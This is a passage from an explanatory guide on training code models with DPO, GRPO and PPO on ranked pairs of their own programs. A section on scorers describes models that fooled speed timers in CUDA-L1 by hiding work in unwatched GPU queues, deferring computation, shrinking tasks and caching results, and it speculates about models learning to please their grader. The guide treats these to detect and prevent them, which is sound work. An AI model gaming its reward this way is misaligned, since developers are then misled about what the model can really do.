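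Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the chosen and rejected programs' log-probabilities. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives what one small DPO step does. Up to a common positive factor, the log-probabilities change by

- g_c·g_c − g_c·g_r for the chosen program;
- g_c·g_r − g_r·g_r for the rejected program.

The overlap g_c·g_r is large when the same changes to the parameters affect both programs. The chosen program gains only if its own term, g_c·g_c, exceeds the overlap. If the gradients g_c and g_r have lengths 10 and 12 and the cosine between them is 0.5, the overlap is 60, so the chosen program changes by +40 and the rejected one by −84. If the cosine is 0.9, the overlap is 108 and the changes are −8 and −36. The loss improves in both cases because the gap between the programs widens.

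*Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two 17-line programs that differ only in line 16, where one computes an area wrongly. The 15 identical lines before it cancel in the DPO loss. The last line is also identical, and correct in both programs, but the loss still lowers its probability in the rejected program because it follows the error.

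The downward push on the rejected program can also make parts of the chosen program less likely. The push on a token's score is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so it is weak for tokens the model already expects. If both programs end with the same line, and the model gives that line's first token a probability of 0.99 after the correct line and 0.90 after the wrong one, the upward push is 0.01 and the downward push is 0.10. The two contexts are nearly the same, so both pushes act on much the same parameters, and the downward push outweighs the upward one. The correct last line then becomes less likely after correct code as well.

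Textual similarity is still an unreliable warning sign. On two chat datasets, Razin and colleagues found that the number of edits separating two answers hardly predicted displacement, while their own measure, the CHES score, predicted it well. The score compares the model's internal representations of the two answers, much as the formula above compares gradients, and takes one pass over the data to compute. Pairs with high scores often had a longer rejected answer. But chat answers rarely differ by a single number, so this result is weak evidence about programs that do. When Wu and colleagues trained two models with plain DPO on debugging pairs that differed by at most 20 lines, both models got worse.

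### Remedies and the evidence for them

#### Raising the chosen program directly

The most common remedy is to add an imitation term on the chosen program. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* on school maths problems, which resemble code in that a program can check the answers. Llama-2-70B-chat wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and those with right answers became the chosen ones. Under plain DPO, the log-probability of the chosen solutions fell during training. With the imitation term, both that log-probability and the model's accuracy rose.

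*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports the opposite result on chat data. The second row below gives its results as the percentage of answers that a judge model preferred to GPT-4-Turbo's, corrected for length.

| Test | Before training | Imitating the chosen answers | Plain DPO | DPO with an imitation term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, Llama-2-70B-chat | 55.6 | 65.2 | 61.8 | 73.1 |
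| Chat, LLaMA-3-8B | 3.7 | 0.3 | 9.4 | 4.3 |

Adding some imitation to DPO probably helped on maths because imitating the chosen solutions helped by itself, as the second column shows. The chosen chat answers were better than the rejected ones but not necessarily good, and imitating them did harm. Passing programs are probably more like the maths solutions, but a developer can check by briefly training the model to imitate its own passing programs before adding an imitation term to DPO.

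The best weight for the imitation term differs just as much. Pang and colleagues averaged the term over tokens, tried weights from 0.25 to 2, and settled on 1. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a best weight of 0.03 on chat data. In that paper, a weight of 0.5 made the imitation term about as large as the DPO loss at the start, which implies that the term was also an average. The two weights are therefore comparable, and the first is more than 30 times the second.

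DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only when the chosen program has lost probability. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that they designed it for pairs a few edits apart, on which DPO can lower accuracy. With Δ again standing for the change in log-probability since the start, the loss is

−log σ(β(Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected) − λ × max(0, −Δ(chosen)))).

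In the example that ended at −42 and −50, Δ(chosen) is −2. With λ = 5, the penalty is 10, which cancels the difference of 10 and returns the loss to 0.693. If the chosen program had gained probability, the penalty would be zero and the loss would be the same as in ordinary DPO. In the 2026 chat test, DPO-Positive scored 4.5, about as badly as the imitation term.

The same researchers got a better chat score, 14.4, by using DPO on pairs with a clear difference in score and plain imitation on the eighth or so with the smallest difference. On a second chat benchmark, though, this model did worse than the one trained with DPO alone.

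Developers can filter the pairs instead of changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, adding an imitation term to the loss prevented the drop in refusals, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores raised refusals more. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more than that made the refusal rate fall again. A developer with 3,000 pairs would therefore keep 150 to 450.

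#### Rejecting programs the model really writes

The effect of training depends on how probable the rejected program is beforehand. The table shows a model choosing among four tokens. One training step lowers the rejected token's score and raises the other tokens' scores in proportion to their probabilities.

| Token | Before | After rejecting D | After rejecting A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 60% |
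| B | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| C | 9% | 6% | 11% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1% |

Rejecting a token that the model rarely picks moves probability to the token it already favours, and the other tokens lose probability. If one of those other tokens belongs to the correct program, this step makes that program less likely. Rejecting the favoured token instead makes every alternative more likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the first case the squeezing effect and links it to models that repeat themselves after DPO. On-policy pairs reduce the effect because the model gives its own samples a reasonable probability. For off-policy pairs, the same work describes a remedy, which is to make the rejected answers more probable before DPO starts.

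This fits the *PLUM* result that artificially mutated failures made all four models worse. But on-policy pairs do not fully prevent the problem, because it also occurred in the refusal experiment, where the models wrote both answers themselves. These pairs also become outdated as the model changes. A rejected program whose log-probability has fallen from −38 to −50 is about 160,000 times less likely than when the model wrote it, and further training on the pair lowers the probability of a program the model already almost never writes.

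#### Stopping earlier

Ren and colleagues give some of the clearest evidence that DPO training on code can run for too long. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the 5,000 tasks of APPS, first for three passes through the pairs and then for more, to match the amount of training in their own method.

| Training | HumanEval | APPS | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| DPO, three passes | 74.4 | 9.3 | 7.8 |
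| DPO, more passes over the same pairs | 66.5 | 2.0 | 4.1 |

The longer run lost more than the shorter one had gained. Xu and colleagues had an even worse result on CodeContests, where the model solved no problems after one DPO run, as the next section describes.

A common way to decide when to stop training is to keep the version with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. *Focused-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), *Code-Optimise* and *CodeDPO* all did this. The method catches memorisation but can miss displacement, because the loss also improves when the log-probabilities of a pair's preferred and rejected programs fall from −40 and −38 to −42 and −50. Pang and colleagues instead held back 1,000 of the training problems to choose the best version. For code, the equivalent is to sample new programs for held-out tasks and run the tests, which takes more computation but measures what the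 developer wants.

#### Leaving shared code out of the loss

Since the code after an error causes much of the trouble, several methods leave it out. In *Focused-DPO*, a model writes ten programs and ten tests for each task, and mutual scoring ranks them as in *CodeDPO*. For each pair, Zhang and colleagues find the code the two programs share at the beginning and end, double the weight of the part in between, and drop the shared ending from the rejected program's score. In one example, programs that continued from the correct version of the middle part passed 90% of the time, compared with 3% for those that continued from the faulty version.

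Ren and colleagues go further in StructureCoder and drop the shared ending from both programs. They cut a block, such as a loop or an "if" statement, out of an expert solution and have the model fill the gap five times. Tests separate good fillings from bad ones, and the loss is computed only on the filling. The surrounding code is always correct because it comes from the expert.

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, StructureCoder scored 10.8% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 7.8% for plain DPO. When the researchers put the shared ending back into the loss, the score fell to 8.2%, so leaving it out seems to account for most of the difference. But the same change raised the HumanEval score from 75.6% to 77.4%, and scores on the other benchmarks barely changed. For the 7-billion-parameter model, StructureCoder, Focused-DPO and plain DPO were within a point of each other on LiveCodeBench.

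Wu and colleagues found that models began to lose the ability to write complete programs when training counted only the changed lines in both programs of a pair. StructureCoder may avoid this because its blocks are complete pieces of code and its training ends with the longest blocks, up to whole programs.

A cruder mask ignores common tokens wherever they occur. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* that just 69 distinct tokens made up 55% of the text in chat pairs and 86% of the overlap between chosen and rejected answers. Leaving such tokens out of the DPO score made the two answers' gradients less alike and raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate on a chat benchmark from 49.7% to 52.8%. Saini and colleagues don't claim that this solves the problem in general, and it looks risky for code because the masked tokens include "and",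 "or", "in", "is", the asterisk, the closing bracket and line breaks. Swapping "and" for "or" is a classic Python bug, and this mask would leave those tokens out of the loss.

### What to log

Most of the warning signs are cheap to record.

- **The two log-probabilities separately**, as changes from the frozen copy. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracks the chosen answers' changes for every training pair at successive checkpoints. The share of pairs whose chosen program has lost probability is useful too, because an average can hide it.
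- **The same figures on held-out pairs**, to tell a general shift from memorisation.
- **The log-probability of correct programs that are in no pair.** If the chosen programs fall and these rise, the displacement is probably benign. If both fall, the model is moving away from correct code.
- **The pass rate on new samples** for held-out tasks, at every checkpoint.
- **What the failing samples look like**: their length, how many don't run, and how many repeat lines or break off.

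A small fall in the chosen programs' log-probability is no reason to stop a run while the pass rate is still rising. If the pass rate also falls, the quickest fix is to go back to an earlier checkpoint. Training can then resume with an imitation term added to the loss, or with different pairs.

### When a program fools the scorer

The logs above can all look normal while the model learns to cheat, because they rely on the same tests and timers that ranked the programs. Program G in the earlier list of candidates always returns False. If the tests for the duplicate exercise contained no list with a duplicate, G would pass them all. It would also be the fastest, so a developer ranking by speed would choose it over three correct programs. Training would then make "return False" more probable relative to all three.

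Accidental test errors mostly dilute the data, as described earlier, but ranking programs by speed favors exploits. Suppose half of a model's programs for each task pass, and one in a hundred of all its programs passes by fooling the timer. If the developer picks a passing program at random, they will choose an exploit about 2% of the time. If they draw 100 programs and pick the passing one with the fastest measured time, they will choose an exploit whenever the sample contains one, which is 63% of the time. The next model will write exploits more often, and even a small sample will then contain one.

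#### What happened in CUDA-L1

The best-documented case is *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to speed up CUDA programs, which run on NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs). The method is called contrastive because the prompt shows the model two earlier programs for the task with their measured speeds. It uses no ranking loss. The model compares the two programs, describes a plan and writes a new program. It is trained by online reinforcement learning with GRPO, and its reward is the new program's speed.

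On the 250 tasks of KernelBench, the final programs ran 3.12 times as fast as the original code on average. The median speedup was 1.42 and the largest was 120. Against a stronger baseline, code that Claude 4 had rewritten to use CUDA Graphs, the median speedup was 1.20, and 147 of 229 programs were faster. GRPO without earlier programs in the prompt reached an average speedup of 2.41. Adding randomly chosen earlier programs lowered it to 2.14, so earlier programs helped only when they included fast ones.

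In an early version, the average speed-up appeared to be 18-fold. KernelBench's timer watched only the GPU's main queue of work, and 82 of the 250 programs had moved work to additional queues that it didn't watch. Li and colleagues found other exploits as well:

- Some programs returned an object that did the calculation only when something read the result, which happened after the timer had stopped. Outside users who examined the published code found this one.
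- Some reduced the size of the task, for example by processing fewer inputs at a time.
- Some stored earlier results by memory address and returned them for new inputs. These answers should have failed the correctness check, but a few were close enough to pass.

Li and colleagues first fixed how they measured programs. The timer now waits for all queues, and a check confirms that the output exists in memory before the clock stops. They tested correctness on 1,000 random inputs, compared with five in earlier work. Each program ran on a dedicated GPU for 30 minutes, alternating with the original code in random order. They required confirmation on a second GPU for any speed-up above threefold or more than twice the previous best.

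Li and colleagues also had another model inspect a program when its reward jumped, with the three most similar known exploits as examples. They capped rewards at 1.5 standard deviations from the average so that no single program could dominate. They told the model in the prompt not to store results or change the size of the task, but found that prompt instructions were not enough to prevent the timer exploit.

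Limiting the reward would achieve little with ranked pairs. A false 18-fold speed-up already counts as one win, the same as a real 10% lead, and a program that uses the exploit still wins every pair. However, the developer can inspect the whole set of pairs before training starts, whereas in online reinforcement learning new exploits can appear and earn rewards within the same run.

#### Learning to please the grader

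A model may also learn to aim for whatever its grader rewards, rather than only exploiting particular loopholes. Training on many kinds of task might favour this, because working out what the grader rewards helps on every task, while a trick that fools one timer helps only on tasks with that timer. A developer could test for this by telling a model that its grader rewards one thing and its users want another, then checking which its answers follow.

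This argument applies better to online reinforcement learning than to training on a fixed set of pairs. A model that trains once on old pairs can't try a new trick and be rewarded for it, which should weaken the effect. But if a developer repeats the loop many times with the same scorer, the model regains much of that opportunity.

### Checking the scorer

The simplest check is to rank programs with some of the tests and keep the rest hidden. If 95% of the chosen programs pass the hidden tests before training but only 80% of the new model's top-ranked programs pass them afterwards, the model has probably learned something about the visible tests. A single hidden test using a list with a duplicate would expose program G. Hidden tests don't catch programs that give correct answers but fool the timer, as many in *CUDA-L1* did.

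Reading programs catches exploits that nobody thought to test for. Programs with the largest leads, such as one ten times as fast as the next, are worth reading first because exploits are more common among them. Estimating how common exploits are overall still requires a fairly large random sample. If a developer reads a random 50 of the chosen programs and finds no exploits, the true rate could still be about 6%.

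A second scorer helps only if it can't fail in the same way as the first. Another timer that measures the same queue would have passed all 82 programs. A timer that measures the whole process from outside, until the program has written its result to a file, would have caught both the extra queues and the delayed calculation. The second scorer can be slow because it only has to check the chosen programs. The cases where the two scorers disagree are the best ones to read.

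After fixing a scorer, the developer has to rescore all the candidates and rebuild the pairs, because the old pairs still include exploits as chosen programs. If a model has already trained on those pairs, it is best to go back to the last version from before that training, since new samples from the trained model would contain the same exploits.

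## Repeating the loop, and the comparison with online reinforcement learning

Pairs collected before training contain the mistakes of the untrained model. Training removes some of these mistakes, so the pairs become less useful. The developer can then collect new pairs from the improved model and train again. Online reinforcement learning updates the model more often, training it on each small batch of programs before it writes the next one.

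### Why pairs go stale

Suppose a model leaves the sort out of 20% of its programs for the duplicate exercise and ends the loop one step early in another 10%. Two-thirds of the rejected programs then lack the sort. After a round of training, the model leaves out the sort only 2% of the time but ends the loop one step early in 12% of its programs. Six out of seven failing programs in a new sample would then have the loop error, but most of the old pairs would still be about the sort.

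The set of useful tasks also changes, because only tasks with mixed results produce pairs. A new round of sampling adds some tasks that used to be too hard and drops some that have become too easy.

Developers can check whether pairs are stale by recomputing the log-probabilities of the rejected programs. The model has little left to learn from a pair once it almost never writes the rejected program.

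### Running another round

A second round repeats the four steps with the trained model. The developer must decide whether to keep the original frozen copy or replace it with the model from the end of the previous round.

Replacing it lets the model move further. In the derivation of DPO, the best model was the frozen copy with each program's probability multiplied by e^(r(y)/β) and then rescaled. If every round starts from a new frozen copy, these factors multiply. After k rounds, the best model gives each program a probability proportional to

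P₀(y) × e^(k × r(y)/β),

which is the same as one round with β divided by k. In the earlier example, with β = 1 and a frozen copy that passes 20% of the time, the best model passes 40% of the time after one round, 65% after two and 83% after three. With the original frozen copy, it would stay at 40% however many rounds the developer ran. Actual training on pairs doesn't stop neatly at these targets, but resetting the copy does loosen the limit on how far the model can drift, which is a risk if the scorer has a flaw.

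A compromise is to move the copy a small step towards the current model after each update. Xu and colleagues tried this with PPO on APPS, whose tasks come in three levels of difficulty. The share of tasks that a 34-billion-parameter model solved within five attempts rose from 42.3% to 44.4% at the introductory level and from 14.6% to 18.0% at the interview level. They suspect that a fixed copy keeps the model too close to its starting point on hard tasks.

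#### What extra rounds have gained

In *PLUM*, Zhang and colleagues compared a single round of training with repeated rounds. In the repeated version, they divided the tasks into groups, trained the model on pairs from some of the groups, and then had the updated model write the programs for the next ones. The later pairs therefore come from a more recent version of the model, but the total set of tasks is the same. The table gives the percentage of LeetCode tasks solved at the first attempt.

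| Model | Before training | DPO, one round | DPO, repeated | KTO, one round | KTO, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5-Chat | 33.9 | 36.7 | 37.2 | 35.6 | 37.2 |
| MagiCoder-DS | 19.4 | 22.2 | 23.3 | 22.8 | 22.8 |

These percentages are consistent with a benchmark of 180 tasks, on which the single round gained three to six tasks and repeating the loop added zero to three more. Zhang and colleagues take this as confirmation that online learning has an advantage. The difference is in the direction they claim, but one to three tasks could easily be chance.

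Xu and colleagues saw a much larger effect when they trained Llama-2-7B to give safe answers in conversation. After DPO on pairs from an existing dataset, 71.8% of its answers were safe. They also tried ranking the model's own answers with a trained reward model and replacing the frozen copy after each round. With this method, 86.7% of answers were safe after one round and 99.7% after two, which left almost no room for improvement in the third and fourth. In every round, though, the answers scored lower on helpfulness than those of the model trained on the dataset's pairs.

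### GRPO from the beginning

If each round covers only a few hundred programs, the procedure is close to online reinforcement learning. The usual online algorithms, however, give each program a reward instead of forming pairs. A program's advantage is its reward minus the reward the model could have expected on that task. A correct answer therefore has a larger advantage on a hard task than on one the model nearly always solves.

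Proximal policy optimization (PPO) estimates the expected reward with a second network, the value model, which also has to be trained. Shao and colleagues introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in 2024 as an alternative that needs fewer computing resources. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) explains that GRPO does without the value model by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing their rewards.

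1. The model writes a group of programs for one task.
2. The scorer gives each program a reward, such as 1 for passing all tests and 0 for failing.
3. Each program's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training raises the probability of programs with a positive advantage and lowers that of programs with a negative one.

Suppose two of eight programs pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each passing program has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failing program has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Passing programs are rarer, so each has an advantage of larger magnitude, and the eight advantages add up to zero.

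For the fourth step, let ρ be a program's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. At the start of the update, ρ is 1 for every program. GRPO maximises the average of advantage × ρ over the group. (In practice, the software computes this ratio for each token and averages over the program.)

Clipping keeps each update small. With a limit of 20%, a token stops contributing once its probability reaches 1.2 times what it was when the model wrote it, if the program passed, or 0.8 times, if the program failed. Many versions also subtract a KL penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the model, as in the objective from which DPO is derived.

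#### The contrast inside GRPO

The formula doesn't mention pairs, but with pass-or-fail rewards it compares passing programs with failing ones. Leaving clipping aside, the objective for the group above is

(2 × 1.73 × average ρ of passes − 6 × 0.58 × average ρ of failures) / 8

= 0.43 × (average ρ of passes − average ρ of failures).

So GRPO trains the model to widen the gap between the two averages, and only the factor in front depends on how many programs passed. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives this form and rewrites it as a sum over all pairs of one passing and one failing program. The example has 2 × 6 = 12 such pairs.

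For k passes in a group of G programs, the factor is √(k(G − k))/G, which is also the standard deviation of the rewards. In a group of eight, it is 0.33 with one pass, 0.43 with two and 0.50 with four. If all the programs pass or all of them fail, there is no gap to widen and the group contributes nothing. GRPO therefore needs tasks that the model solves only some of the time, as does training on ranked pairs.

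*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* describes two popular variants in terms of this factor. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so lopsided groups get less weight. A group of eight with one pass then has 44% of the weight of an evenly split group, compared with 66% under ordinary GRPO. DAPO discards groups in which every program has the same result.

#### How close this is to DPO

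*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, without clipping and with pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO and DPO both build their updates from the gradient for a passing answer minus the gradient for a failing one. They differ in the weight they give each pair of answers. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order, while GRPO's weight depends on the share of programs that passed.

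*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) argues that this is enough to make GRPO a different method. If a group contains only two answers, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, their advantages differ by 2.0. Adding two worse answers, with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2, shrinks that difference to about 0.9. In DPO, the weight of a pair never depends on which other answers are in the group. Both papers are right, since the first is about the direction in which each comparison pushes the model and the second is about the strength of that push.

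The source of the programs probably matters more than either point. A DPO pair can push probability towards a program that nobody has scored, as in the three-answer example, and training on fixed pairs never reveals this shift. In online training, a bad program that becomes more probable soon turns up in a new sample, fails its tests and loses probability again. Clipping also stops the push on a program's probability after a small change, whereas DPO can keep widening the gap between the two programs in a pair for thousands of steps.

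### How many programs a group needs

If GRPO works by comparing passes with failures, a group of two programs should be enough. When one passes and the other fails, their advantages are +1 and −1, and the update is much like training on one fresh pair. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested groups of two against groups of 16 in *It Takes Two*. The smaller groups kept 98.1% of the performance with one-eighth of the sampled answers and 21% of the training time.

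For the same number of programs, sampling in groups of two yields rare successes about as often as sampling in groups of 16. If the model solves a task 1% of the time, a group of 16 has a 15% chance of containing both a pass and a failure. A group of two has only a 2% chance, but 16 programs make eight such groups, and the chance that at least one of them is mixed is again about 15%. On tasks of medium difficulty, more programs are wasted with groups of two, because at a 50% success rate both programs in a group get the same result half the time.

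Small groups also make the advantages noisier. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) compared groups of two, four and eight for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that training fluctuated less as the groups grew, though each step took more computation. It notes that the developers of DeepSeekMath used groups of 64. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4 to 32 with 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics and found that larger groups did better than smaller ones only when the computing budget was large. This fits the result from groups of two, which performed slightly worse but used much less computation.

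#### Adding a pair loss to GRPO

*AMIR-GRPO* (Yari and Koto, 2026) combines the two methods. It samples eight answers per question and applies GRPO as usual, then adds a DPO-style loss on every pair of answers in the group whose rewards differ by more than a set margin. It adjusts the weight of this loss during training to keep its share of the total loss within a fixed range.

They argue that GRPO uses too little of the information in a group. Eight answers with different rewards can form 28 pairs, but GRPO computes only eight advantages from them. It also averages over the tokens in each answer, so a failing answer of 200 tokens gets a quarter of the penalty per token that a failing answer of 50 tokens gets, which makes long wrong answers hard to get rid of.

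Yari and Koto trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. First-attempt scores on GSM8K stayed within 0.2 points of those from ordinary GRPO. Scores on six other mathematics benchmarks all rose, by 0.2 to 5.6 points. For example, the 3-billion-parameter model went from 19.0% to 23.1% on LiveMathBench.

It is less clear why this works. The added loss also averages over tokens, so it weakens the push on long answers in the same way. With pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO already compares every pass with every failure, so the pairs would add no new comparisons. The gain may come from a stronger push on wrong answers, or from the finer rewards in this experiment, which also depended on the answer's format and on how well the model judged its own confidence. None of the tests involved code.

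### PPO against DPO on programming contests

DPO does surprisingly badly in the experiments that people most often cite against it, given how similar its comparisons are to GRPO's. In one set, Xu and colleagues trained CodeLlama models on APPS and CodeContests. For APPS, the table gives the percentage of tasks solved within five attempts. For CodeContests, the model wrote 1,000 programs per task and used the public tests to choose up to ten to submit.

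| Training | APPS introductory, 7B | APPS introductory, 13B | APPS introductory, 34B | APPS competition level, 34B | CodeContests, 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30.0 | 33.7 | 38.6 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| DPO on the dataset's programs | – | – | – | – | 0.0 |
| DPO with repeated sampling | 20.9 | 33.0 | 34.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 29.4 | 36.4 | 44.4 | 9.1 | 22.4 |

DPO made every model worse than it was after imitation training. PPO improved the two larger models, and on the hardest APPS tasks it more than doubled the 34B model's score. The tests scored programs with nearly perfect accuracy, so wrong labels can't explain much of the difference.

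The model that scored zero on CodeContests was trained on pairs in which both programs came from the dataset, so its score isn't evidence about self-generated pairs. After one pass through the training pairs, the model wrote mostly meaningless fragments of code.

The APPS result is more relevant, but those pairs were only partly self-generated, because Xu and colleagues used dataset solutions when all five samples failed. In the table, the 34B model after imitation training solved 38.6% of introductory test tasks and 3.9% of competition-level ones within five attempts. Unless the training tasks were much easier, most of the chosen programs came from the dataset, while the rejected ones came from the model. The model could then lower its loss by learning to distinguish dataset solutions from its own programs, a problem described earlier for pairs from two fixed models.

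Imitation training should have reduced this difference in style, because it had brought the model closer to the dataset's programs. When Xu and colleagues trained the 13B model with DPO, it solved 12.8% of APPS tasks within five attempts if it had first been through imitation training, and 0.24% if it had not. With PPO, the figures were 15.1% and 13.8%. PPO therefore depended much less on imitation training, perhaps because all of its programs came from the model itself.

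PPO also had more training and more tuning. It ran for 16 passes through the tasks and DPO for one, because DPO got worse with more. Xu and colleagues tried several batch sizes for DPO, and changing β made little difference, but they developed a whole set of improvements for PPO. These turned out to be essential:

| PPO on APPS, 34B model | Introductory tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Batches of 64 programs | 18.0 |
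| With normalised advantages | 38.1 |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3 |
| With a slowly moving frozen copy as well | 44.4 |

The first version of PPO did less than half as well as imitation training and far worse than DPO. A team that stopped there would have concluded that DPO was better than PPO, the opposite of the published finding.

A cleaner comparison in the same paper uses chat data, where the repeated version of DPO trained only on ranked pairs of the model's own answers. A separate reward model, not used in training, gave the answers an average score of 0.532 after imitation, 0.611 after DPO on existing pairs, 0.678 after DPO on the model's own answers and 0.718 after PPO. Using the model's own answers thus closed more than half of the gap between ordinary DPO and PPO. When GPT-4 compared answers to 100 questions, PPO beat the repeated version of DPO 36 times, lost 28 times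 and tied 36 times. PPO still came out ahead, but by much less than on code.

### *Afterburner* and what its plateau means

The other frequently cited comparison is about fast code. In *Afterburner*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to improve a program step by step. At each step, the model receives the task, its best program so far and that program's measured time and memory use, then writes a new version. They report that gains from imitation training and DPO soon level off, while GRPO raises the pass rate from 47% to 62%.

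The steps in this comparison take place after training, when the finished model repeatedly revises its own program, so they are not training rounds. After ten steps, the model trained by imitation reached 48.7% and the one trained with GRPO reached 61.7%. The published table that includes DPO gives results after four steps, on 300 LeetCode tasks. Its speed score is the average share of human solutions that the model's program equals or beats.

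| Training | Pass rate | Speed score | Pass rate without feedback | Speed score without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 48.3 | 26.6 | 46.3 | 25.4 |
| DPO | 51.7 | 28.5 | 50.3 | 27.3 |
| GRPO | 57.0 | 40.8 | 52.5 | 34.2 |

GRPO passes 16 more of the 300 tasks than DPO, a lead of about 5 percentage points. The lead shrinks to about 2 points when the model doesn't see the measurements of its previous program, so much of it came from making better use of that feedback. GRPO's lead in speed is larger and remains without the feedback.

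Du and colleagues trained the DPO model on human programs rather than its own. They drew three human solutions to a task, gave the model the middle one to improve, and used the most efficient as the chosen program and the least efficient as the rejected one. These pairs ranked programs by efficiency, whereas half of the weight in the GRPO reward was on correctness, so DPO was unlikely to improve the pass rate as much as GRPO.

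The two models were also trained very differently. The GRPO model first imitated 2,071 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, which showed it how to reason before writing code. It then made 20 passes through 984 tasks, writing 16 programs per prompt, or about 315,000 programs in total if each task appeared once per pass. DPO made one pass through about 91,000 pairs and changed only a small set of added parameters. The experiment is good evidence that the whole GRPO recipe works better than the whole DPO recipe, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from learning online.

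A fair test of self-generated pairs would give every method the same starting model, tasks, tests and total number of sampled programs. One copy of the model would train on all its pairs at once, a second on several rounds of pairs, and a third with online reinforcement learning. Both programs in each pair would come from the model being trained. Neither study meets those conditions for code, so they don't show how much a developer loses by staying with offline pairs.

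### Choosing between offline pairs, rounds and online training

Offline pairs are still in use. Olmo 3 (2025), the LLM-jp-4 chat models (2026) and JetBrains's Mellum (2025) were all trained on them, but the answers were ranked by a judge model or by the size of the model that wrote them, not by tests.

The scorer's speed alone can determine which method to use. Suppose a developer has 5,000 tasks, samples eight programs for each, and can run 100 programs at once. Online training makes 20 passes through the tasks.

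| Method | Programs to score | Scoring time at 1 second each | Scoring time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline pairs, one round | 40,000 | 7 minutes | 3 days |
| Three rounds | 120,000 | 20 minutes | 8 days |
| Online training | 800,000 | 2 hours | 56 days |

Short unit tests are hardly an obstacle to online training, but scoring that needs careful timing, a long test suite or human judges probably rules it out. The delay is worse than the totals suggest, because in the simplest form of online training the expensive processors wait while each batch is scored. They can keep working if the model trains on slightly older programs, but that brings back the problem of stale data. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao et al.) recommends two precautions for learning from older data: limiting how far each update moves the model, and deliberately choosing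 or weighting the data.

Online training also needs more infrastructure, because sampling, running programs and training all have to work together for the whole run, and a fault in any of them stops the others. With offline pairs, the developer can finish each stage before starting the next, and can try five learning rates on the same pairs without resampling. After a failed online run, the developer usually has to sample all the programs again.

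Neither approach is stable by default. Xu and colleagues' model scored zero with one and lost more than half of its introductory score with the other. Offline training is safer mainly because failures waste fewer resources and the developer can look for exploits before training starts.

For most developers, a sensible first step is one round of training on offline pairs of the model's own programs. If the pass rate on held-out tasks rises, a second round is reasonable, since it takes about the same resources as the first and needs no new software. It is best to use new samples for the second round and compare the result with training longer on the old pairs, because otherwise a gain from the extra training could be mistaken for a gain from fresher data.

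Online training makes more sense when the scorer takes seconds, incorrect programs rarely pass the tests, and there is enough computing power for hundreds of thousands of programs. The results on APPS suggest that hard tasks benefit most. A developer with a tight budget can start with small groups and enlarge them later.

If a second round brings no gain, the developer should, before building an online system, count the tasks that some of the model's programs pass and others fail. If nearly every task is now too easy or still too hard, GRPO will have as few useful comparisons as DPO did, and new tasks of the right difficulty will help more than a new algorithm.

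## Measuring the gain and finding its cause

A model that scores three points higher on HumanEval after training on ranked pairs has solved five more of the 164 problems, which could be luck. Even if the gain is real, training the model to imitate the chosen programs alone might have raised the score as much. Telling these explanations apart takes some statistics and a few extra training runs.

### Counting successes with pass@k

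Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests for a problem, averaged over the problems in a benchmark. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate on a single attempt. Drawing exactly k programs per problem gives an unreliable estimate, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew a larger number n, counted the c programs that passed, and calculated

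pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of k programs in which every program fails. If 2 of 20 programs pass and k is 5, there are 15,504 possible groups of five, and 8,568 of them contain only failures. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 8,568/15,504, or about 0.45.

Chen and colleagues show that treating the measured success rate as exact gives estimates that are too low on average. Here, that shortcut would take the rate as 2/20 and calculate 1 − 0.9⁵, which gives 0.41.

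Pass@k also depends on the temperature. A higher temperature adds randomness, which makes each program less likely to work but makes the programs differ more, and that helps when only one of many has to pass. For a model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Training may change which temperature suits a model, so trying several before and after training makes the comparison fairer.

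### Sharpening old abilities or adding new ones

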